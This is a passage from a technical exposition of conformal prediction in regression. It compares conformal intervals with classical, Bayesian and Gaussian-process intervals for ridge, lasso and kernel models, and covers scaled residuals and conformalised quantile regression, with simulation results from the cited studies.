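The classical interval is exact if the model is linear and the noise is normal with constant variance. Vovk and colleagues showed that it is a conformal interval that assumes a stronger symmetry than exchangeability. Under the normal model, all lists of outcomes that share certain totals, such as the sum of squared outcomes, are equally probable. Ranking the new case against all these lists gives the classical formula.

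With K covariates and a constant term, the classical interval is infinite before case K + 3. A conformal interval can be finite from case 1/α onwards, whatever the number of covariates, which is case 20 for a 95% interval and case 200 for a 99.5% interval. Vovk and colleagues simulated 600 cases with 100 covariates, so the classical interval became finite at case 103. For the first 102 cases, they used only the ten covariates they considered most important.

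For larger samples, Burnaev and Vovk compared conformal intervals with the best ones available under the normal model. In the Bayesian interpretation of ridge regression, the coefficients are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/λ, and the noise is normal with known variance σ². The new outcome is then normal with mean ŷ and variance (1 + g)σ², so the Bayesian interval is ŷ ± zσ√(1 + g), where z is 1.645 at the 90% level. If these assumptions are true, no shorter interval has the right coverage given the data and the new covariates.

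Their theorem, first published in 2014, assumes that

- the covariate vectors are independent draws from one distribution, whose matrix of second moments Σ exists and is invertible
- the true coefficients are independent of the covariates
- the outcomes are linear in the covariates, plus independent normal noise with variance σ².

The number of covariates stays fixed as n grows. Let B and C be the upper end-points of the Bayesian interval and of the conformal interval based on signed residuals. Then

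√n(B − C) → N(0, β(1 − β)/f(ζ)² − σ²μᵀΣ⁻¹μ),

where β = 1 − α/2, f is the density of the noise, ζ is its β-quantile and μ is the mean covariate vector. The lower end-points behave in the same way. The difference between the two intervals therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

If the model includes a constant term, the last term of the variance equals σ². At the 90% level, the difference between the conformal and Bayesian end-points then has a standard deviation of about 1.86σ/√n. This is 0.19σ with 100 cases and 0.019σ with 10,000, compared with an interval half-width of about 1.645σ. At the 99% level the standard deviation rises to about 4.8σ/√n, because the conformal end-point depends on the few largest residuals, whereas the Bayesian one comes from a formula. The limiting distribution is centred on zero, so to this order the conformal interval is as likely to end inside the Bayesian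 one as outside it. The theorem also holds for λ = 0, which is least squares.

When the number of covariates grows in proportion to the number of cases, however, *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026), which uses ridge regression to forecast dynamical systems, finds that neither Bayesian nor conformal intervals are always narrower. The Bayesian width accounts for uncertainty about the coefficients, while the conformal width reflects actual prediction errors, including bias from the ridge penalty.

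In the same regime, *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (2025) proves that the realised coverage of full conformal ridge regression converges to the nominal level. Realised coverage is the long-run coverage of intervals built from one data set. The naive method systematically undercovers in this regime. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) adds that, under idealised assumptions, full conformal prediction, the jackknife+ and the jackknife-minmax become equivalent in large samples.

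### A wrong prior

Gammerman and Vovk tested what happens when the Bayesian assumptions are false. They drew five coefficients from a standard normal distribution and generated 100 training cases and 100 test cases, with covariates spread evenly between −10 and 10 and noise of variance 1. They did this ten times. With the correct penalty, λ = 1, the conformal and Bayesian intervals had the right coverage and practically the same average width.

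They then set λ to 10,000, which amounts to assuming that the coefficients are about 1% of their real size. The conformal intervals kept their coverage but became much wider. The Bayesian intervals hardly changed in width, but those with nominal 90% coverage contained only about 15% of the outcomes.

A rough calculation explains both results. The average square of each covariate is 33, so 100 cases contribute about 3,300 to each diagonal entry of XᵀX, and the penalty adds 10,000. Ridge regression then keeps only about a quarter of each coefficient, and the typical prediction error grows from about 1 to about 10. The Bayesian interval remains about ŷ ± 1.7 because its formula takes the noise variance as known and doesn't use the residuals, so it gives the user no warning that the model predicts badly. The conformal interval widens because it is computed from the residuals, which are now large,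 and its width shows the user how poor the predictions are.

### Comparison with classical intervals

Lei and colleagues compared conformal and classical intervals in three simulated settings at a nominal level of 90%. In setting A, the outcome is linear in independent normal covariates, with normal noise of variance 1. In setting B, the outcome is a sum of nonlinear functions of the covariates, and the noise has heavy tails and infinite variance. Setting C is linear, but has correlated covariates and heavy-tailed noise that is larger for some cases than for others. The table gives average lengths over 50 repetitions, with coverage in brackets.

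| Setting | Full conformal | Split conformal | Jackknife | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *100 cases, 10 covariates, least squares* | | | | |
| A | 3.53 (90.4%) | 3.84 (90.5%) | 3.40 (89.2%) | 3.48 (90.0%) |
| B | 6.59 (91.5%) | 7.38 (89.8%) | 6.27 (90.1%) | 8.71 (93.3%) |
| C | 20.6 (90.4%) | 24.9 (89.6%) | 19.2 (89.2%) | 33.9 (94.3%) |
| *500 cases, 490 covariates, least squares* | | | | |
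| A | 8.05 (90.3%) | – | 26.1 (88.3%) | 24.2 (86.7%) |
| B | 53.5 (88.2%) | – | 76.0 (88.1%) | 69.3 (85.8%) |
| C | 228 (89.6%) | – | 278 (86.9%) | 259 (85.2%) |
| *500 cases, 490 covariates, ridge regression* | | | | |
| A | 3.35 (90.3%) | 3.38 (90.7%) | 3.33 (90.0%) | 23.8 (100%) |
| B | 5.95 (90.5%) | 5.89 (89.5%) | 5.78 (90.3%) | 69.3 (99.9%) |
| C | 15.5 (90.6%) | 15.0 (90.2%) | 14.7 (90.0%) | 250 (99.8%) |

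Classical intervals are the shortest in setting A with 10 covariates, where all their assumptions are true. Full conformal intervals are only about 1.5% longer, and split conformal intervals are 10% longer. In settings B and C the classical intervals are too long, because a few extreme errors inflate the estimate of the noise variance. Conformal intervals depend on a quantile of the residuals, which extreme errors barely affect.

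In setting A with 490 covariates, replacing least squares with ridge regression shortens the full conformal intervals from 8.05 to 3.35, with 90% coverage in both cases. An interval built on the true regression function would have length 3.29. The table omits split conformal prediction with least squares because half the data, 250 cases, is too few to determine 490 coefficients.

The length of 8.05 makes least squares look better than it is. With so many covariates, its prediction errors have a variance of about 1 + 490/9, or 55, so an interval centred on the prediction needs a length of about 24 to cover 90% of outcomes. The jackknife and classical intervals are about that long. Lei and colleagues computed the full conformal sets on a grid of trial values, and the sets are probably shorter because the grid ended not far beyond the observed outcomes. Such a cut-off is legitimate, and Lei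 (2017), in *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy*, notes that restricting the search to the range of the old outcomes lowers coverage by at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.4 percentage points here. But the same cut-off would have shortened the other intervals too.

The ridge results also seem to come from an easy problem. Ridge regression had an average squared error of 1.009 in setting A, barely above the noise variance of 1. Lei and colleagues describe ten coefficients of ±1 on standardised covariates. If those covariates had variance 1, even the best penalty would leave an average squared error above 3. The covariates probably contributed much less to the outcome than described, so shrinking nearly all the coefficients towards zero did little harm. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty helps when there are almost as many covariates as cases, but the size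 of the gain depends on this design.

### The lasso

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of the sum of their squares. It minimises half the sum of squared residuals plus λ times this penalty, which makes many coefficients exactly zero. The covariates with non-zero coefficients form the active set. The lasso is useful when only a few of many covariates matter, but it complicates the conformal calculation because the active set can change with the trial value, and the residuals are then no longer linear functions of that value.

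Lei found that the lasso residuals are still piecewise linear in the trial value. The calculation starts with a trial value equal to the lasso's own prediction for the new case, because adding a case that lies on the fitted surface does not change the fit. As the trial value moves away, the active coefficients change linearly, much as in least squares on the active covariates alone. When an active coefficient reaches zero or a new covariate enters the active set, the algorithm computes new slopes and continues to the next such change. Within each piece, it finds the end-points of the prediction set by comparing lines, as before.

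This gives the exact prediction set, a union of intervals, from a single lasso fit to the old cases. Lei proved that the set is one interval if the quantities gᵢ, which he calls cross-leverage scores, stay between −1 and 1 when computed on the active covariates, for every active set along the way. In his experiments, this condition held even when the active set changed often.

In a simulation with 200 cases, 500 covariates and five non-zero coefficients, the exact 90% intervals had an average length of 3.61 and covered 89.5% of outcomes. Split conformal intervals were 13% longer, at 4.09. The grid method's intervals had an average length of 4.15 and covered 93.7%, because rounding to too coarse a grid widened them. For each data set, the exact method took 7.8 seconds, the grid method 94 seconds and the split method 0.01 seconds.

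According to *Computing Full Conformal Prediction Set with Approximate Homotopy* (2019), when the path is followed exactly, the number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case and repeated matrix inversions can be numerically unstable. *Conformalization of Sparse Generalized Linear Models* (2023) offers a faster algorithm for the lasso and related models. On five data sets, it was more accurate than an earlier approximate method for the lasso and 3 to 66 times as fast.

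Choosing λ involves what Lei calls an accuracy–stability trade-off. A large λ keeps the active set small, so the old residuals hardly change with the trial value and the new residual quickly becomes the largest. But the fit is poor, and the residuals are large from the start. A small λ makes the residuals smaller but less stable. The shortest intervals come from an intermediate λ.

Choosing λ by cross-validation on the old cases alone breaks the symmetry required for the coverage proof. Lei chose λ this way in two experiments with real data, and coverage still stayed close to 90% for every value he tried.

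### When the linear form is wrong

Vovk and colleagues distinguish a hard model, on which coverage depends, from a soft model, which affects only the width of the intervals. In conformal regression, the hard model is exchangeability, and linearity is part of the soft model. If the true relationship is curved, marginal coverage does not change, but the intervals are wider than necessary and can miss the response in predictable regions of the input space.

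Suppose that y is exactly x² and that x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line is flat, at a height of 1/3. With many cases, the 90% conformal interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.81 for every x. It contains every outcome with x between −0.9 and 0.9 and none of the others. Marginal coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but conditional coverage is zero at both ends of the range. Adding x² as a covariate would shrink the intervals to practically zero width.

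In Lei's simulations with 100 cases, 10 covariates and normal noise of variance 1, the exact lasso intervals had an average length of 3.51 when the true relationship was linear and 5.98 when it was a sum of curves. They covered about 90% of outcomes in both simulations. Knowing the true curves would have reduced the length in the second simulation to 3.29. In a separate comparison of five regression methods, Lei and colleagues found that a method designed for sums of curves did best on such data.

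Adding squares and products of the covariates lets a linear model fit curves, but it does not always shorten the prediction intervals. In the Boston Housing data, going from 13 covariates to 103 this way shortened the lasso intervals considerably. In a data set on the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, going from 10 covariates to 64 made almost no difference.

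## Kernel machines and Gaussian processes

An analyst who fits curves with a linear model has to choose which squares and products of the covariates to add. Kernel methods avoid this choice by basing each prediction on the old cases that resemble the new one. They measure the similarity of two cases with a kernel, a function K(x, x′). A common kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical covariates and falls towards 0 as the covariates get further apart. A larger θ gives a narrower bandwidth, the distance over which cases count as similar.

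### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression minimises the sum of squared residuals plus λ times a penalty on the function f, which is large if f varies quickly. The solution is always a weighted sum of similarities to the old cases:

f(x) = β₁K(x₁, x) + … + βₙK(xₙ, x), with β = (K + λI)⁻¹Y,

where K without arguments is the table of similarities between the old cases. Ordinary ridge regression is the special case in which K(x, x′) multiplies the matching covariates of the two cases and adds up the products.

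Most of the linear algorithm carries over to kernel ridge regression. If K is the kernel matrix with the new case included, the hat matrix is K(K + λI)⁻¹, which does not depend on any outcome if the kernel and λ are fixed in advance. Every residual is therefore still a linear function of the trial value, and the end-points still give the exact prediction set. The computation is heavier because K has a row and a column for each case. Inverting K + λI takes O(n³) time, after which each new case takes only O(n²).

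Burnaev and Vovk's theorem does not apply to the Gaussian kernel, because it assumes a fixed, finite number of covariates and the Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many.

The exact algorithm also requires squared error. Some kernel machines use other loss functions, for instance to limit the influence of outliers, and their residuals do not change linearly with the trial value. For these, Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, fit the predictor once with an arbitrary trial value. They then bound how much any score could change under another trial value and enlarge the prediction set to allow for it. The enlarged set contains the full conformal set, so it keeps the coverage guarantee. If K(x, x) is 1 and the slope of the loss is at most 1, the extra length is at most 8/(λ(n + 1)), where λ is the weight of the penalty relative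 to the average loss. With 999 cases, this bound is 0.08 for λ = 0.1 and 8 for λ = 0.001. For smooth losses, Razafindrakoto and colleagues reduce the extra length by also estimating how the fit changes with the trial value.

### Predictors that fit every case exactly

For kernel ridge regression, Burnaev and Nazarov write the factor 1 − hᵢ, which links raw and leave-one-out residuals, in terms of λ:

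raw residual = (λ/mᵢ) × leave-one-out residual, with mᵢ = λ + vᵢ.

Here vᵢ measures how poorly the other cases determine the curve at xᵢ. It is near 0 if many similar cases surround case i and near K(xᵢ, xᵢ) if none do. If vᵢ is 0.1, the raw residual is half the leave-one-out residual when λ = 0.1 and about 1% of it when λ = 0.001.

At λ = 0 the factor is zero. With a Gaussian kernel and no repeated covariates, the fitted curve then passes through all n + 1 points for every trial value. All the raw residuals are therefore zero and the full conformal set is the whole number line, as with a linear model with more coefficients than cases.

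Exact fits are common in engineering, where analysts approximate a slow computer simulation whose output contains no noise. Pion and Vazquez (2025) study this setting in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*. They point out that the model's own intervals shrink to single points at the cases it was fitted to. These intervals contain every fitted outcome at every nominal level, so their coverage on the fitted data cannot be used to judge their coverage on new cases.

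Leave-one-out residuals fix the full conformal set, because the residual for each case comes from a curve that did not have to pass through that case. Suppose the similarity between two cases halves with each unit of distance, λ is 0, and the old cases (x, y) are (1, 2), (2, 2), (4, 1) and (5, −1). The prediction for a new case at x = 3 is 0.4 times the sum of the two neighbouring outcomes, or 1.2. If the new case has trial value y, the leave-one-out residuals of the old cases are 1, 1.2 − 0.4y, 1.4 − 0.4y and −1.5, and that of the new case is y − 1.2. The table shows the 80% sets for the three kinds of residual used with linear models.

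| Score | 80% set |
|---|---|
| Raw residual, λ = 0 | the whole number line |
| Raw residual, λ just above 0 | −0.33 to 2.40 |
| Studentised residual, λ just above 0 | −0.33 to 2.54 |
| Leave-one-out residual, λ = 0 | −0.33 to 2.70 |

In exact arithmetic, the raw residuals fail only at λ = 0, although rounding errors can cause trouble when λ is tiny. When λ is positive, the residuals all contain the factor λ, but Papadopoulos (2023) notes in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* that a common factor does not change the ranking. Without it, the score is the leave-one-out residual divided by mᵢ, and this ratio does not vanish as λ approaches 0.

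Splitting the data also works, but it leaves fewer cases for training. On the Boston Housing data, Papadopoulos compared a split method that held back a quarter of the cases with full conformal prediction based on the same kind of model. The nominal 90% intervals had an average width of $10,400 with the split and $8,300 without it. On a data set of 167 servo mechanisms, the calibration set was so small that the split method's 95% intervals were infinite.

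### Bandwidth, penalty and shape

The bandwidth affects interval width through the leave-one-out residuals. If the similarity in the example halved with every tenth of a unit, no case would resemble any other. All the leave-one-out predictions would be close to 0, and the 80% set would run from about −2 to 2, ignoring the covariates. If the similarity halved only every 100 units, the prediction would be the average of the two neighbours, and the set would run from about −0.5 to 3.5. Both sets are about 4 long, compared with 3.0 for the original bandwidth.

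As with the lasso, choosing the penalty λ involves a compromise. A large λ pulls the predictions towards 0, and a small λ lets the curve follow the noise in the old outcomes.

The choice of residual determines how the interval's width varies between cases. If the trial value has little effect on the old scores, the half-width is roughly proportional to m at the new case for raw residuals and to √m for studentised residuals, and it is constant for leave-one-out residuals. With a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0.1, m is just above 0.1 where old cases are dense and 1.1 far from all of them. With raw residuals, intervals far from the data are then about 11 times as wide as those in dense regions. They are about 3.3 times as wide with studentised residuals and the same width with leave-one-out residuals. Burnaev and Nazarov show that the interval approaches a constant size as the new case moves away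 from the data, because the prediction returns to 0 and the old residuals no longer depend on the trial value.

### When the Gaussian process model is right or wrong

A Gaussian process is a probability model for an unknown function in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The covariance between the values at two points is the kernel multiplied by a variance σ². If the observations contain normal noise with variance σ²λ, the best prediction equals that of kernel ridge regression, and the new outcome has variance σ²m. The model's own interval is therefore ŷ ± zσ√m, with the same z as in the Bayesian interval for ridge regression. Its coverage depends on the kernel and λ being right.

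Burnaev and Nazarov tested this interval and four conformal versions, which used absolute or signed residuals, each either raw or leave-one-out. They simulated functions of one and two covariates, drew the training covariates uniformly and tested the intervals on a regular grid. They varied θ, λ and the true noise, and estimated σ² from the data. The table gives the coverage of the model's own 90% intervals when the data came from a Gaussian process with two covariates and the training set had 1,500 cases. The noise variance is given relative to the function's variance.

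| θ | Noise 10⁻⁶, λ = 10⁻⁶ | Noise 10⁻⁶, λ = 0.1 | Noise 0.1, λ = 10⁻⁶ | Noise 0.1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.4% | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 90.8% | 99.0% | 80.8% | 90.7% |
| 1,000 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Estimated | 91.0% | 99.1% | 92.0% | 90.6% |

Setting λ = 0.1 overstates the noise in the almost noiseless data, so most of the model's intervals are too wide. With noisy data, λ = 10⁻⁶ understates the noise and reduces coverage to 81% at θ = 100. Coverage of the conformal intervals stayed within 2.9 percentage points of the nominal level in every setting, at levels of 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%.

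For a function that did not come from a Gaussian process, the model's 90% intervals covered between 65% and 99.8% of the outcomes, depending on θ, λ and the noise. In the worst setting, its 99% intervals covered only 81%. The conformal intervals again stayed within 3.2 percentage points of the nominal level. Deviations of this size are consistent with the guarantee, which is an average over data sets. The design also departs slightly from exchangeability, because the test cases lie on a grid and the training cases do not.

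In the simulations with one covariate and Gaussian process data, the conformal intervals closely followed the model's own intervals and widened sharply near the ends of the data. With almost no noise and λ = 0.1, the conformal intervals were usually narrower than the model's because their noise level comes from the residuals, not from λ.

### Conformal Gaussian processes

Papadopoulos divides each leave-one-out residual by a root of the model's variance mᵢ for that case. With the square root, the score is |leave-one-out residual|/√mᵢ, which ranks cases in the same order as the studentised residual. An error of a given size gets a lower score where the variance is larger, so the intervals are wider there.

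This score also rules out the unbounded sets that raw residuals can produce. Let Q be (K + λI)⁻¹ for all n + 1 cases, so that mᵢ = 1/Qᵢᵢ. When the trial value rises by one, the new case's signed score rises by √Qₙ₊₁,ₙ₊₁ and old case i's signed score changes by Qᵢ,ₙ₊₁/√Qᵢᵢ. The old case's change is smaller in absolute value, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Each old case therefore counts towards the p-value only for trial values in a bounded interval around the prediction, and the conformal set is always a single finite interval if there are enough cases for the nominal level.

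Papadopoulos compared the scores on ten simulated data sets, each with 500 training and 1,000 test cases. In one experiment the model had the correct kernel settings. In another, a tenth of the cases had noise ten times as large, and the settings were estimated from the training data. The table gives average widths, with coverage in brackets.

| Interval | Correct model, 90% | Correct model, 99% | Outliers, 90% | Outliers, 99% |
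|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.22 (89.7%) | 1.91 (99.0%) | 1.83 (91.5%) | 2.87 (97.4%) |
| Conformal, raw | 2.36 (89.4%) | 4.82 (99.1%) | 1.94 (89.8%) | 5.16 (99.0%) |
| Conformal, studentised | 1.21 (89.5%) | 1.91 (98.9%) | 1.72 (89.7%) | 3.87 (99.0%) |
| Conformal, leave-one-out | 1.38 (90.1%) | 2.95 (98.9%) | 1.88 (89.6%) | 4.09 (99.0%) |

When the model is correct, the studentised score adds practically no width to the intervals, whereas raw residuals nearly double the width at the 90% level. With outliers, the model's own 99% intervals miss the true value more than twice as often as they should, and the conformal intervals have to be about a third wider than the model's to reach 99% coverage.

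Papadopoulos tested five kernels on four real data sets. With every kernel, the model's own 99% intervals missed between 2.6% and 5.6% of the outcomes. The kernel had little effect on the width of the 90% conformal intervals. On the Boston Housing data, for example, the studentised intervals had average widths between 8.1 and 8.3 for all five kernels. The score affected width more, especially at high nominal levels. On a data set of 209 computer processors, the 99% intervals with one kernel had an average width of 253 for the studentised score, 334 for raw residuals and 537 for leave-one-out residuals.

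Kernel ridge regression with raw residuals and separately tuned settings gave an infinite average width on the processor data, even at the 90% level. A single unbounded prediction set makes the average infinite. Such sets arise easily at the 99% level because, with about 188 training cases, a trial value stays in the set if just one training case has a score at least as large as the new case's.

As with the lasso, the coverage guarantee does not strictly apply when the analyst chooses the settings from the old cases alone. Pion and Vazquez's remedies are to choose the settings on separate data or to choose them again for every trial value, but the second is slow and destroys the straight lines. The effect seems small in practice. On the housing and processor data, the conformal 90% intervals missed between 10.2% and 11.8% of the outcomes, slightly more than the intended 10% for every combination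 of kernel and score. These combinations share the same data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that tuning caused the shortfall in coverage.

*Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) describes some misspecification as nearly certain in practical chemistry models and uses conformal prediction to correct for it. This correction assumes that the cases are exchangeable. *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) points out that this assumption fails in geostatistics and computer experiments when researchers fix the measurement and prediction locations in advance.

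### Predictive distributions

A single prediction interval doesn't give the probability that a house will sell for less than $250,000. In *Conformal predictive distributions with kernels*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2017) compute a distribution for the new outcome by ranking signed residuals instead of absolute ones. Each of the n old cases then has a single end-point. These end-points divide the number line into n + 1 stretches, and by the ranking argument the new outcome is equally likely to fall in each.

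In the example with four old cases, the studentised end-points are −0.14, 1.71, 1.86 and 2.09. They divide the line into five ranges, and the method assigns a probability of one fifth to each. These probabilities are averages over data sets, like the coverage of an interval. Cutting off equal probabilities at both ends gives a prediction interval. A finite 90% interval of this kind needs 19 old cases, unless the method breaks ties at random, whereas one based on absolute residuals needs 9.

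The probability of falling below a value must not decrease as the value rises. Vovk and colleagues proved that studentised residuals always satisfy this condition. Raw and leave-one-out residuals can violate it when a case has extremely high leverage.

The location of the predictive distribution depends on the kernel. Vovk and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome was a sum of sines and cosines of two covariates plus normal noise. For a new case at the corner of the covariate range, the distribution was close to the ideal Bayesian one with either the true kernel or a general-purpose kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖), but was in the wrong place with a linear kernel.

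No choice of kernel makes the shape of the distribution adapt well to the new case, because the shape comes from the residuals of all the old cases. Vovk and colleagues showed this with 1,000 cases in which x was uniform between 0 and 1 and y was uniform between −x and x. The distributions for x = 0 and x = 1 were almost the same, although y is always 0 at x = 0 and can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 at x = 1. A 90% interval of constant width would run from about −0.59 to 0.59 and contain every outcome for x below 0.59, but only 59% of those at x = 1.

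## Scores that let the width vary: scaled residuals and quantile regression

With plain absolute residuals, split conformal prediction gives every case an interval of the same width. If some cases are noisier than others, the intervals are too narrow for the noisier cases and too wide for the rest. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) illustrates this with two groups whose noise has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. If the groups are equally large, the noise is normal, the predictor gives the exact mean and there are many calibration cases, the 80% interval is the prediction ± 0.42. It contains practically every outcome in the quieter group but only 60% of those in the noisier group.

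Half-widths of 0.13 for the quiet group and 0.64 for the noisy one would cover 80% of each and average 0.38, which is shorter than the constant half-width. But varying the width does not always shorten the intervals on average. At the 50% level, the constant half-width is 0.13, while half-widths that cover half of each group average 0.20. The constant interval is shorter because it covers 80% of the quiet group, where narrow intervals are enough, and only 20% of the noisy group.

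### Scaled residuals

A scaled residual is the absolute residual divided by σ(x), an estimate of how large the error tends to be for a case with covariates x:

|y − f(x)| / σ(x).

The analyst fits both f and σ to the training set, computes the scaled residuals of the calibration cases and takes the k-th smallest as q, with the same k as before. The interval for a new case is f(x) ± qσ(x).

Suppose σ is $10,000 for a flat in a large modern block and $50,000 for a converted farmhouse, and q is 1.6. The interval then extends $16,000 on either side of the prediction for the flat and $80,000 for the farmhouse. An error of $20,000 is unusual for the flat, with a score of 2, but ordinary for the farmhouse, with a score of 0.4.

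The coverage guarantee holds even if σ is badly wrong, because the analyst fixes σ before scoring the calibration cases. Only the relative size of σ across inputs affects the intervals, since doubling σ everywhere halves q and leaves every interval unchanged.

The studentised score for Gaussian processes also widens the intervals far from the old cases, but with fixed kernel settings it does so whether or not the outcomes there are noisier. For noisy data, a useful σ has to be estimated from the outcomes as well.

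### Estimating how hard a case is

The usual way to obtain σ is to fit a second model to the errors of the first. Kato, Tax and Loog (2023), in *A Review of Nonconformity Measures for Conformal Prediction in Regression*, trace this approach to the 2002 paper that introduced the split method. The analyst computes the absolute residuals on the training set, fits a model to their logarithms and takes the exponential of its prediction as σ(x), which keeps σ positive.

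Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that this method suffers from the same overfitting as the naive intervals. Calibration corrects the overall level of σ by making q larger, but it cannot restore lost information about which cases are hard to predict. If a neural network fits its training set almost perfectly, the remaining residuals contain very little information for the second model to learn from. Fitting the second model to errors on cases that were not used to train the first avoids this problem but requires more data or more computation.

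Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2014), in *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, avoid a second model altogether. Their predictor is a weighted average of the outcomes of the k nearest neighbours, and they measure difficulty in two ways:

- λ is the total distance from the case to its k nearest neighbours, divided by the median of this total over the training set.
- ξ is the standard deviation of the neighbours' outcomes, also divided by its median over the training set.

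A large λ means that few earlier cases resemble the current one, and a large ξ means that the outcomes of the similar cases vary widely. Papadopoulos and colleagues built six scores from these quantities, dividing the residual by a constant γ plus λ, ξ or both, or by exponential versions of these sums. The exponential versions are more sensitive to unusually large values of λ or ξ.

They tested the scores on the Boston Housing data and on 4,177 abalone, a shellfish whose age the predictor estimates from its size and weight. The table gives average widths for the split method with γ set to 0.5, in thousands of dollars for the housing data and in years for the abalone. The averages leave out the widest tenth and the narrowest tenth of the intervals.

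| Divisor of the residual | Housing, 90% | Housing, 99% | Abalone, 90% | Abalone, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 41.6 | 6.7 | 16.6 |
| γ + λ | 12.0 | 33.5 | 6.4 | 14.5 |
| γ + ξ | 12.2 | 41.3 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| γ + λ + ξ | 11.3 | 31.1 | 6.1 | 14.4 |

Both measures help at the 90% level, but disagreement alone brings almost no gain for housing at the 99% level. The housing experiment used only four neighbours, and four outcomes can agree by chance. It also used 99 calibration cases, so q at the 99% level is the largest of the 99 scores. One case with a large error and a small ξ can then widen every interval. The gains in the table may also be somewhat overstated, because leaving out the widest tenth hides the occasional very wide interval that a variable score can produce.

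The distance measure also works with full conformal prediction because it depends only on the covariates, so the scaled residuals are still linear in the trial value. With this score, the full version reduced the width of the 99% intervals on the housing data from 33.5 to 25.1. The exact algorithm can't be used with the disagreement measure, which changes with the trial value whenever the new case is among an old case's neighbours.

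Analysts can use ξ with other predictors, but it measures difficulty less well for them because neighbours' outcomes also differ where the true curve is steep, even though a linear model may predict a steep line perfectly.

An analyst can also estimate difficulty by training an ensemble of neural networks and measuring the variance among their predictions. This variance reflects uncertainty about the fit more than noise in the outcomes, because with plenty of data the networks agree on the average outcome even where individual outcomes vary widely. Mean-variance networks, which Dewolf and colleagues include in their experiments, predict the noise variance along with the mean. An ensemble of them captures both kinds of uncertainty. Random forests provide similar estimates from their individual trees.

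### The stabilising constant

An estimate of σ close to zero can turn an ordinary error in a calibration case into a very large score and raise q for every case. In a new case, it shrinks the interval almost to a point. Analysts therefore often add a constant β to the divisor and use the score |y − f(x)|/(σ(x) + β), which gives the interval f(x) ± q(σ(x) + β). The γ in the nearest-neighbour scores above serves the same purpose.

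A large β makes the divisor nearly constant and brings back the plain residual's uneven coverage. In the example with two groups, dividing by the exact σ gives 80% coverage in each group. With β = 0.1, coverage is 91% in the quiet group and 69% in the noisy one. With β = 1, it is 99.8% and 60%, nearly the same as without scaling. β must therefore be small compared with typical values of σ, but large enough to protect against bad estimates. Kato and colleagues cite a study of random forests in which all reasonably small values gave similar widths.

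### Conformalised quantile regression

Scaled residuals always give an interval centred on the prediction. House prices, medical costs and many other outcomes are skewed, so a symmetric interval reaches too far on one side. Romano and colleagues start from quantile regression, which estimates the value that a given share of outcomes fall below. For the 95% quantile, fitting minimises the pinball loss, which is 0.95 per unit of distance when the outcome lies above the curve and 0.05 when it lies below. The two kinds of error balance when 5% of the outcomes lie above the curve.

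For a 90% interval, the analyst fits a lower curve l(x) at the 5% quantile and an upper curve u(x) at the 95% quantile, using the training set alone. The range between them already varies in width, but its coverage depends on how good the curves are. Conformalised quantile regression, or CQR, corrects it with the score

E = max{l(x) − y, y − u(x)}.

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer curve, with a minus sign if the outcome lies inside the range. The interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q, where q is the k-th smallest score in the calibration set.

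Suppose the curves for a house are at $250,000 and $330,000. A sale at $340,000 has a score of $10,000, and a sale at $300,000 has a score of −$30,000. If q is −$5,000, the range was too wide on average, and the corrected interval is $255,000 to $325,000. The ranking argument still applies, so marginal coverage is at least 90%.

CQR changes the fitted model as well as the score. Plain and scaled residuals can both use an existing predictor of the average outcome, but CQR needs two new quantile curves. These curves are fitted for one nominal level, so an analyst who also wants 99% intervals should fit another pair. Comparing CQR with scaled residuals therefore means comparing different fitted models, even if both methods use random forests.

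The two methods also correct errors differently. CQR adds the same q to every interval, whereas a scaled residual multiplies every width by the same factor. Suppose an analyst's quantile curves in the two-group example give both groups half the width they need. CQR adds 0.14 at each end, which gives 96% coverage in the quiet group and 64% in the noisy one. A scaled residual whose σ is half the right size everywhere still covers 80% of each group. Dewolf and colleagues saw the same contrast when they multiplied the true standard deviation by five.

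Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 data sets at the 90% level, with 20 random splits of each. The table gives average widths, with each outcome divided by its mean absolute value.

| Method | Ridge regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residual | 3.06 | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Scaled residual | 2.94 | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| CQR | – | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Quantile curves without calibration | – | 2.23 | 1.49 |

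All the conformal intervals covered about 90% of outcomes. The uncalibrated curves covered 92.6% with random forests and 88.5% with neural networks. CQR gave the shortest intervals on 10 of the 11 data sets.

The size of CQR's lead over scaled residuals is less certain. Romano and colleagues set β to 1, which worked considerably better than 0, but they report no values in between. Since the outcomes had a mean absolute value of 1, this β was probably larger than σ for most cases, so the widths could vary only moderately. They also tuned the quantile levels of the CQR forests by cross-validation to shorten the intervals. Several data sets have skewed outcomes, such as the number of comments on a blog post, which favour a method with asymmetric intervals.

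CQR's misses can fall unevenly above and below the interval. Calibrating each end separately at 5% guarantees the error rate at each end, but it lengthened the neural network intervals from 1.40 to 1.58. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) compared CQR with another way of calibrating quantile curves. They proved that both approach the ideal intervals in large samples under additional assumptions, and found that CQR usually gives tighter intervals in finite samples.

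### The limit on conditional coverage

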